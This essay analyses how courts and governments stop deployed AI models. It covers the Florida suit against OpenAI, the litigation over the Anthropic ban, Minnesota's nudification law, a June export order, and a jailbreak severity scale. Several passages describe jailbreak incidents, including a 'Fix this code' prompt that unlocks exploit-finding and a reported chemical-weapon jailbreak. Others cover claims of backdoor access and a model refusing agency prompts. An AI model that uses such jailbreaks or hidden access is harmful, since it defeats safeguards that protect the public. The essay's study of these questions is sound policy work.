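Florida's suit against OpenAI was in federal court for part of the summer. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

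On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists his requests. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards. It would also have to stop misrepresenting the product's safety and accuracy. Other requests concern the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person and its tendency to prolong conversations. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, still listed the motion as under deliberation in November.

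Keeping minors off ChatGPT would interrupt a deployed model for a whole group of users. The halt to development would not take an existing model away from anyone, although it has attracted more attention. The restriction on minors fits the lawsuit better, because if OpenAI misled Florida parents about a product that harms their children, keeping those children off it would address the wrong fairly directly.

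It is much harder to justify a ban on building models in California on the basis of misleading advertisements in Florida. As evidence of the danger, Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. These incidents are serious, but their victims were mostly outside Florida and the agents were not answering Florida consumers. The incidents might help prove that OpenAI's claims about safety were false, but the usual remedy for false claims is to stop making them.

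Uthmeier's motion also uses OpenAI's own statements against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Altman had indeed publicly agreed that developers need to pace frontier development. But OpenAI asked for rules that would apply to every laboratory, and an injunction would bind only OpenAI.

The case before Kahn involved a named man, a woman who said he was threatening her, and a company that had already done what the order required, so he did not have to decide whether GPT-4o was safe in general. The Florida court would have to decide a question close to that one for every model OpenAI has yet to build, based on allegations that OpenAI contests. It would also have to define an adequate independent guardrail. A judge can consult experts but has no staff to test models, and would depend on the parties to report whether the company was complying.

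### Two courts on the ban against Anthropic

In the Anthropic litigation the roles were reversed, and judges had to decide whether a government had acted lawfully when it cut people off from a deployed model, including staff at its own agencies. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk the following week. FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports that, according to an Anthropic executive's statement to the court, six agencies had ended their contracts or stopped using its technology by late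 March.

The Pentagon had used two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts. So on 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one designation and the wider ban, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over the other designation.

About two and a half weeks later, Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco that blocked the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and the Pentagon from enforcing the designation. She found that the measures were probably unlawful, were causing Anthropic irreparable harm, and appeared designed to punish the company. Pentagon records listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. The government's lawyer had argued that officials feared Anthropic might later subvert the Pentagon's systems, but Lin saw no legitimate basis for inferring sabotage from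 a company's open insistence on limits.

The judge made the ruling final on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record as slim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. By August, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

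Officials' own conduct made it hard to believe that Anthropic was a national security risk. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have treated it as essential to national security. Right after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company they were "very close". Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that an empty appeal to it is "not a blank check" to punish critics. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before acting. The Pentagon remained free to choose any supplier.

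The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached a different result on many of the same facts. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The four factors for such a stay are nearly the same as those in *Winter*. The three judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses even if it won. They expressed no view on who was right about the law. They refused the stay because they thought "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company was outweighed by the harm of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

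The two courts also disagreed about the harm. Judge Lin found that the government's actions had chilled speech, but the D.C. Circuit said Anthropic had not shown any chilling during the lawsuit and treated its losses as mainly financial. The difference matters under the test because judges usually treat a loss of free speech as irreparable but weigh lost income against the other side's needs.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a risk. He reasoned that Anthropic had shown it was willing to enforce its restrictions through training, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. He also held that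 the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, rather than for its opinions, and had given it notice and a chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises what the majority accepted as proof. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, so the judges relied on the company having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. They also cited requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. Lin's record describes one such episode, at the Centers for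 Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which blocked some of its prompts. Nothing suggested that the agency thought Anthropic had acted in bad faith.

The two statutes and the remedy each court had to consider explain part of the difference. The Washington case concerned only what the Pentagon and its contractors buy for the Pentagon's own work, where a customer's distrust is a natural reason to buy elsewhere. Lin was considering a government-wide ban and a boycott that covered private work. Even so, the majority in Washington accepted a prediction about Anthropic's behaviour that Lin had found baseless, so the choice of court clearly mattered.

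Both rulings stand for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as fully in force for the procurements it covers, despite the permanent injunction in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. If a government has several legal grounds for a stop, it can lose on one and keep much of the stop through another.

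### xAI and Minnesota's ban

A company can also ask a court to suspend a law that could force it to interrupt a model. Minnesota has banned "nudification" since 1 August 2026. Websites and software developers may not let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image that shows intimate parts the original did not. Violators can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. xAI, whose image tool Grok Imagine can edit photographs, sued three days before the ban took effect and argued that the law restricts free speech. It also says Grok already has "rigorous protections" against such images.

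In early September, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's ban on "nudified" images, which the governor had signed in May. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to seek emergency relief, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships weighed heavily in the state's favour, because Minnesota has an interest in protecting the public from sexualised images.

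On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court above Frank, granted the injunction and suspended enforcement while xAI's appeal continues. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the judges did so in one sentence and gave no reasons. Nobody outside the court can tell whether they thought the law was probably unconstitutional or disagreed with Frank about the harm. In an emergency, judges may explain less than Lutnick did in June, when his letter cited two legal provisions, even though defenders of courts often say that judges, unlike officials, must explain themselves.

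### Applying the test to the June order

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June to have the June export order set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic, which was negotiating with officials, did not join the suit.

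No judge ruled on the request, but it illustrates the four-part test. Legion would first have needed standing, where it had an advantage over most American customers. The order left Americans free to use both models, so the government could have argued that a customer with an all-American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to withdraw the service from everyone. That customer could have replied that the order predictably forced Anthropic to do so. Legion would not have needed this argument for its Canadian developers, because the order covered them directly. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

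On the likelihood of winning, Legion's main argument would have been strong, because answering a prompt probably does not export anything. But it would have had to defeat both provisions in Lutnick's letter, since either might support the order alone. A less visible but perhaps greater obstacle was that Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law plaintiffs normally use to have an agency's decision set aside. Legion might therefore have had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution. Judges rarely accept the first argument. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything else, rejected its claim that the government had acted entirely outside its powers.

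Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A company generally can't recover lost business from the federal government, and in April the D.C. Circuit had treated such unrecoverable losses as irreparable. Legion had sued within 11 days, so a judge could hardly have accused it of delay, as Frank had accused xAI. The government would have answered that Legion could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Legion would have needed evidence, such as failed tests or departing clients, that those models were not good enough.

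The balance of interests would have been the weak part of Legion's case. If Lutnick's fear of diversion was sound, lifting the order could do permanent harm, while keeping it would leave some companies with worse software for a few weeks. Judges also know that they see less intelligence than officials do and that voters do not hold them responsible for defence, so they defer most on predictions about danger and on what officials say the country needs. They are less inclined to defer on what a statute means, which is why Legion did better on the export question than it would have done on the balance of interests.

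Legion could still have made two good points about deference. A stay in April would have forced the Pentagon to keep using a supplier it distrusted, whereas lifting the June order would only have let private companies deal with each other again. Legion could also have compared officials' words with their actions, as Lin did. The exemption for Americans and the changing conditions for lifting the order would both have helped its case. A judge might have asked to see the secret evidence privately before deferring to it.

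Legion would have had a better chance with a narrower request. It could have asked the judge to bar Commerce from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion's named staff after verifying their identities. Commerce could not easily have called that unworkable, because three days after the suit it did much the same for its list of trusted institutions. But Anthropic was not a party, so the judge could not have ordered it to restore the service, and Anthropic might have hesitated to upset its negotiations for the sake of one customer.

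A request to lift the whole order would most likely have led to something like the D.C. Circuit's April decision, which refused immediate relief but set a fast timetable. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims.

If the case had continued, the government would have argued that it was moot. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) had dismissed an appeal about citizenship for noncitizen soldiers on that ground, because the Defense Department had withdrawn the policy, had not replaced it, and gave no sign of having withdrawn it to avoid a ruling. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to impose the requirement again, and that courts sometimes keep a case alive when a measure is likely to return and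 would end before they could fully review it. No court has decided whether Commerce may use export controls to cut off a hosted model, and Commerce could rely on the same theory next time.

The lawsuit might also have established some facts. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's allegation that BIS gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with the order, but the Anthropic source who spoke to Axios said the demand came before the legal order. Sworn statements could have shown which account was right, and whether officials explained the danger at all.

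### Slowness, technical skill and the reach of one judge

Critics of judicial control can point to how slowly courts act. A stop that lasts 18 days may be over before a judge rules on it. Judge Lin took about two and a half weeks to provisionally block the ban on Anthropic and more than five months to reach a final decision. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny Anthropic's emergency motion for a stay and more than six months to decide the case. If a model were helping someone attack a hospital that night, a lawsuit would be too slow to stop it.

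Courts can be much faster when the request is small. Kahn acted four days after the woman sued, and OpenAI had little reason to resist. Speed also matters less for review than for an initial stop, because officials can still learn from a ruling months later what they may do next time. But that is true only if the case lasts long enough to produce a ruling, and Legion's did not.

Judges also have little technical training and, unlike AISI or the EU's AI Office, cannot run their own tests, so they depend on the parties to explain how a model works. The Anthropic litigation suggests that this arrangement works better than one might expect. In April the D.C. Circuit ordered both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, and it accepted briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, former military officers and others. The government dropped its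 claim about a back door once Anthropic had a chance to respond. Nobody had a similar chance to test Commerce's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak before Commerce acted on it.

Even after the facts were corrected, the courts in San Francisco and Washington disagreed about the risk. Judges are better at deciding whether officials had evidence for a claim than at designing a safe way to run a model. That is one reason to be more comfortable with courts reviewing decisions to stop a model than with a Florida judge setting development standards for OpenAI.

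The remaining complaint is that one judge can affect far more people than the parties to a case. Plaintiffs can choose a court they expect to be sympathetic, and a single order from Highlands County could delay models for users around the world. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited this power in federal courts, holding that injunctions should generally go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The ruling left open whether a judge may still set aside an agency's decision for everyone, and it did not bind state courts applying state law.

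Narrow relief is easier for hosted models than for many products because a company can restore or remove access account by account. But it can't develop a model for every state except Florida, so the halt that Uthmeier wants would be hard to confine to one state. Appeals are another check. The Eighth Circuit overruled Frank within a month, and a higher court could do the same to a judge in Florida, although OpenAI would probably have to obey the injunction until then.

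## How much evidence and procedure a stop needs

A judge usually hears both sides before deciding on an injunction, while Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic as soon as it arrived. The five ways of stopping a model listed in this table differ in what someone must prove and whether an outsider can check the proof.

| Trigger | What someone must show | Who must show it | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|---|
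| Export control letter | An unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries will obtain the item | The Commerce Department | Nobody outside the government before the letter takes effect |
| Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act | That a withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission | The provider, normally before the decision, and the EU's courts if it appeals |
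| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | That a listed kind of incident has occurred, and that the order is proportionate to it | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company after the order, and a federal appeals court if the company petitions |
| Preliminary injunction | A probable breach of the law, irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in favour of the order | The party that sued | A judge, usually with the other side present |
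| Laboratory's safety framework | That a model has dangerous abilities without matching safeguards, or that its safeguards are failing | The laboratory's staff | The laboratory's executives |

Neither the export rule nor the EU's article sets a probability threshold, so an official who acts on a 5% chance of disaster and one who waits for 50% could both claim to be following the law. The Kill Switch bill has a clearer test, but officials could satisfy it only after an incident.

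Laboratories' safety frameworks depend mostly on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their shared parts. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer gives it more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong. These thresholds are useful before a release. Once a model is public, the problem is more often that somebody has found a hole in its safeguards, and a capability threshold gives little help in judging how serious the hole is. In June, for example, the dispute was over how much of the model's capability Amazon's technique had made accessible.

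### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A government that stopped every model with a known jailbreak would soon have stopped them all. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. It took AISI hours to find a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a US government scientist, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

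Anthropic therefore proposed to measure how serious a jailbreak is. It outlined the idea on 30 June and published an early draft of a scale a few days later. In that draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. Capability gain: how far does the technique take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
2. Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
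3. Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The assessor adds the scores to get a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which is CJS-4, and a database attack taken from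 common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's report would get the lowest rating almost immediately. If weaker models could do the same, the capability gain is zero and nobody needs to score the rest.

The other scores would probably have been less favourable. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris, the security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, described a technique that needs only the words "Fix this code". That takes almost no skill, so it should score near the top for ease of weaponization. The discoverability score is harder to settle because Anthropic gives the top score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and Amazon's technique arguably fitted both descriptions. On breadth, Anthropic describes a request about one particular body of code, but anyone could make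 the same request about other code.

So the rating depends almost entirely on capability gain, the point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed. If the same words had led Fable 5 to flaws in harder code that other models missed, the gain would have been above zero and the high scores would have counted. Checking for such a gain was probably the most useful test anyone could have run in June. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to do this routinely, by reproducing each reported jailbreak, trying variants and running them against other companies' models.

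Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This makes sense for a single flaw, but when the available tools include other models, a jailbreak becomes less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the public is no safer.

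Resilient Cyber bases its main criticism of Anthropic's draft on the history of CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10 on which the security industry rates software flaws. Federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide how quickly to repair flaws. The government has since replaced that approach with one that also considers factors such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The draft likewise leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, which suggests that the right response may be to remove the model from some products and leave it in others.

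The newsletter also says people probably won't trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that a standards group such as OWASP run it instead. OWASP, a software security organisation, is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks but point out that laboratories grade their own and have a reason to grade them low. They want an independent expert to hear appeals. A laboratory could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. For the longer term, they propose an outside clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company.

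Even a trusted score would not be enough to determine whether to stop a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not name a level at which it would withdraw a model. CNAS comes closer by laying out a range of responses, from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access, but it does not tie them to particular scores either.

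Moussouris also thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique, but Anthropic's score does not account for that benefit or for trust in the company. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the order on how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. An official who thinks a company is careless may want to stop its model over a flaw that he would let another company fix in its own.

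### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how likely a danger must be before a stop is worthwhile. Suppose that stopping a model costs $60 million at once, plus $20 million for each day it stays down. If the danger is real, the model will do $500 million of harm a day for 20 days unless somebody stops it.

A 20-day stop without any review costs $60 million plus 20 × $20 million, or $460 million, even if the alarm is false. If the danger is real, the stop prevents 20 × $500 million, or $10 billion. The stop therefore pays if the probability of a real danger, p, satisfies

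p × 10,000 > 460, so p > 4.6%.

Now suppose that a review after two days shows for certain whether the danger is real. If it is not, service resumes, and the mistake has cost $60 million plus two days at $20 million, or $100 million. If it is, the stop continues for the full 20 days and saves $10 billion at a cost of $460 million, a net gain of $9,540 million. The stop pays if

p × 9,540 > (1 − p) × 100, so p > 1.0%.

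A prompt review thus lets officials act on much weaker evidence, because it makes a false alarm cheaper.

Marginal risk has the opposite effect. If attackers could do nine tenths of the harm with other models, stopping this one prevents only $1 billion of harm. Without a review, the threshold becomes $460 million ÷ $1 billion, or 46%. With a review, the net gain from stopping a real danger falls to $540 million, and the threshold rises to $100 million ÷ $640 million, or about 16%.

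| How likely the danger must be for a stop to pay | No review | Decisive review after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Only this model would do the harm | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Other models would do nine tenths of it anyway | 46% | about 16% |

This is why Anthropic's comparison with other models mattered so much. If it was right, the government needed far better evidence to justify stopping Fable 5 alone. The argument is weaker against stopping every comparable model together. Suppose one rival accounts for all nine tenths of the harm that stopping Fable 5 alone would not prevent, and stopping that rival costs the same as stopping Fable 5. Stopping both for 20 days costs $920 million and prevents all $10 billion of harm, so it is worth the cost if the probability of that harm is at least 9.2%. But the US government could not have ordered a stop to Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model in Anthropic's comparison.

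The thresholds in the table compare a stop with letting the model run indefinitely. Officials may also be able to investigate while it keeps running. With the original numbers, a two-day review before any stop costs nothing if the alarm is false. If the danger is real, the review allows $1 billion of harm and is followed by an 18-day stop costing $420 million, for a total of $1.42 billion. Stopping first costs $100 million if the alarm is false and $460 million if the danger is real, so it is cheaper only if the danger is at least 9.4% likely. A 2% suspicion therefore justifies an urgent inquiry, but not a stop if the inquiry can proceed without one.

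The calculation leaves out harm that outlasts the 20 days. An attacker who copies an exploit keeps it, and money is a poor measure of deaths in a hospital, so officials may reasonably stop a model at a lower probability of harm when the harm would be permanent.

It also assumes that everyone reports honestly. If officials will stop a model over a 1% risk, a competitor can cost the laboratory $100 million by raising only a small doubt. The laboratory can also distort the evidence, by comparing its model with others only on easy tasks.

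Reviews can also be wrong. Suppose the two-day review mistakenly clears one real danger in ten, and each mistake allows the remaining 18 days of harm, worth $9 billion. An official who initially thinks the danger is more than about 29% likely would then do better to keep the model down for all 20 days than to rely on the review.

The most serious omission may be the effect on later reports. Amazon sells Claude, and if one call to the government can stop those sales, its managers may hesitate to call again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers already have a reason not to acknowledge reports of jailbreaks, because a written record could help someone suing them prove negligence. The prospect of a forced stop gives developers another reason. Yet ignoring reports also discourages people from making them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had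 produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have faced the same choice with better data. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. A Lion Air MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft, and on 11 March China's regulator was the first to order its country's airlines to do the same. Its reason was that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed in the same phase of flight. European regulators followed on 12 March.

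The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it. On 13 March Canada grounded the MAX because satellite tracking showed that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths. The FAA grounded it hours later, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage. Neither regulator had yet seen the data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders.

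China grounded the 737 MAX on little more than the resemblance between two crashes, which investigators later linked to the same flight control software. The FAA had more information and had waited much longer. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's analysis had suggested that the fault, if uncorrected, might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but did not stop flights while it investigated and Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before that software was ready.

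The comparison with AI fails partly because outsiders have no independent view of a hosted model. Regulators could check Boeing's account against satellite data that did not come from the company. Anthropic says it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, but it holds that data itself.

Grounding the MAX also removed the danger, because other aircraft did not have its fault, whereas an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can try another model. People who use jailbreaks also look for ways around a repair, which is not a problem when fixing a software fault in an aircraft. A record without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft. However, the MAX had crashed twice, while nobody had reported any harm from Amazon's jailbreak.

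### Ordering a food recall

American food law sets a more explicit standard. Under a 2011 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may act when there is a "reasonable probability" that a food is contaminated or breaks certain other rules, and that eating it will cause serious illness or death. The FDA must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once. The company may then have an informal hearing within two days. After the hearing, the FDA must order the recall, or change or cancel its order if the grounds are inadequate. Only the head of the FDA or the health secretary can order a recall.

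The FDA did not issue its first compulsory recall under this law until 2018, when a Las Vegas company refused to recall kratom products that had tested positive for salmonella. Most companies recall dangerous food when the agency asks, partly because they know it can compel them.

The June events began similarly, with officials asking Anthropic to withdraw the models before Lutnick issued his order. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department three days after the order. That wait was not much longer than the FDA's two days, but no rule required anyone at the meeting to decide whether the order should stand.

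Lutnick would have had more trouble meeting the FDA's standard of proof. Amazon's report showed that a safeguard had failed, but a standard like the FDA's would also have required evidence that the failure would probably cause serious harm. Officials have published no such evidence.

A test for salmonella gives roughly the same answer in any competent laboratory, and the law defines contaminated food. No comparable definition exists for a defective safeguard, since every safeguard fails against some prompt. Marginal risk also differs. A company that sells contaminated lettuce cannot defend itself by pointing to a competitor's contaminated lettuce, because each batch makes more people ill. But an attacker who already has an exploit from one model gains nothing by getting the same exploit from a second. A food warning also lets shoppers protect themselves, while the likely victims of a cyberattack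 may never have used the model.

### The case for acting on thin evidence

Evidence of a new danger is nearly always thin at first. If officials wait for proof that a model helps attackers, that proof may come from a successful attack. In the invented figures, most of the thresholds for action are well below a 50% probability, and the FAA's experience shows the harm of waiting for better data while people remain exposed.

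The officials in June may also have had more evidence than they published. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told Amodei that the NSA had verified the jailbreak. It also cites a Semafor report that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access. If officials had good grounds for that suspicion, Anthropic's tests of other models did not address it.

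Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if a "third-party assessment" found unacceptable risks. Forecast International notes that Amazon's report was arguably such an assessment, and that cybersecurity was one of the risks he had named. But he had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Trump's executive order of 2 June had given agencies 60 days to devise a classified method for deciding which models' cyber abilities needed special treatment. Ten days later they had almost certainly not finished, so officials probably had not agreed on even a classified threshold.

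If the NSA verified the jailbreak, that would show that it worked, which Anthropic did not deny, but not how much it added to what attackers could already do. Officials could have tested that within a few days by trying the technique on several models and on harder code. The need for that test is a reasonable case for a stop of a few days while the government improves its evidence, but a weaker case for one that lasted 18 days without a published finding.

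### Notice, reasons and secret evidence

Anthropic received some notice in June through phone calls and, according to its side, a 90-minute deadline. It also had an informal chance to reply, which its officials used to argue that the jailbreak showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios.

The company had no written case to answer. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter. Reuters reported that it cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be accurate if he named a kind of danger without giving the facts behind it. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* (2026) goes too far in saying that there was no written order, but it is right that Anthropic had no formal findings to contest.

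Even short written reasons are useful because they commit officials to one account of the danger. The company then knows what to repair, and a court can later check whether the order addressed that danger. An official who has the evidence can write "this prompt produces working exploits for these systems" in a few minutes.

Some evidence must stay secret, but American courts have let companies see and answer the rest. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence before the final decision, but had no right to the classified evidence. On the same principle, Commerce could have given Amazon's report to Anthropic while withholding any intelligence about foreign spies.

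The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked him twelve questions and requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation on the day they wrote. Kessler answered a few related questions at his July hearing, which S&P Global reported. The table lists the main questions beside officials' public statements at the hearing and elsewhere.

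| What the House members asked | What officials have said |
|---|---|
| What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use? | Kessler cited "our evaluation of the risks" but gave no facts |
| Which technical tests supported the order, and who ran them? | Kessler said that CAISI does such assessments, and described no results |
| Do other public models have the same capability? | An unnamed official said no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos |
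| Did officials ask Anthropic to act first, and give it the facts and a chance to repair the flaw? | Sacks said that they asked and Amodei refused; he did not say which facts they shared |
| What are the criteria for restoring access? | Officials gave several different conditions |
| Will other developers receive such letters? | Kessler said BIS has tools to restrict companies that stay outside the voluntary process |

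Five Democratic senators asked similar questions in August. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026) reports that they wanted to know which standards the government applies, which legal powers it uses, and which agencies decide. The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but warned that unpredictable stops would push customers towards Chinese models.

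### A hearing after an emergency stop

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process, which usually means a hearing first. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy food they considered rotten before the owner had a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. Later cases made clear that the government may delay the hearing in an emergency but must still offer one at a meaningful time.

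*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) shows how soon a review may have to follow a suspension. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, since it had reasonable grounds and an interest in honest racing. But the Court held that the state's failure to guarantee him a prompt decision afterwards was unconstitutional, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

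Fable 5 was unavailable for slightly longer than Barchi's suspension lasted, and Anthropic had no right to a hearing with a deadline for a decision. Its staff talked with officials almost every day and could argue the company's case, but they were bargaining with the department that had issued the order.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), by contrast, the Court allowed up to 90 days between a bank official's suspension and a decision on it. An independent body, the grand jury that indicted him, had already found good reason to suspect him. By analogy, a government might deserve more time to hold a hearing if a qualified outside evaluator had confirmed the danger before the stop. A company should get a faster hearing if officials acted on their own judgement alone.

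Anthropic might still have lost a constitutional claim. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Commerce could have argued that Lutnick's letter regulated only foreign trade and took no property. Even if that argument succeeded, Congress could pass a statute giving companies a hearing, as it did for food.

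### Expiry dates and the return to service

Lutnick's requirement had no end date, so Anthropic had to persuade him to act before it could restore the service without a licence. If a stop has an expiry date, officials must renew it to keep the model offline, and justify that decision with whatever they have learned since.

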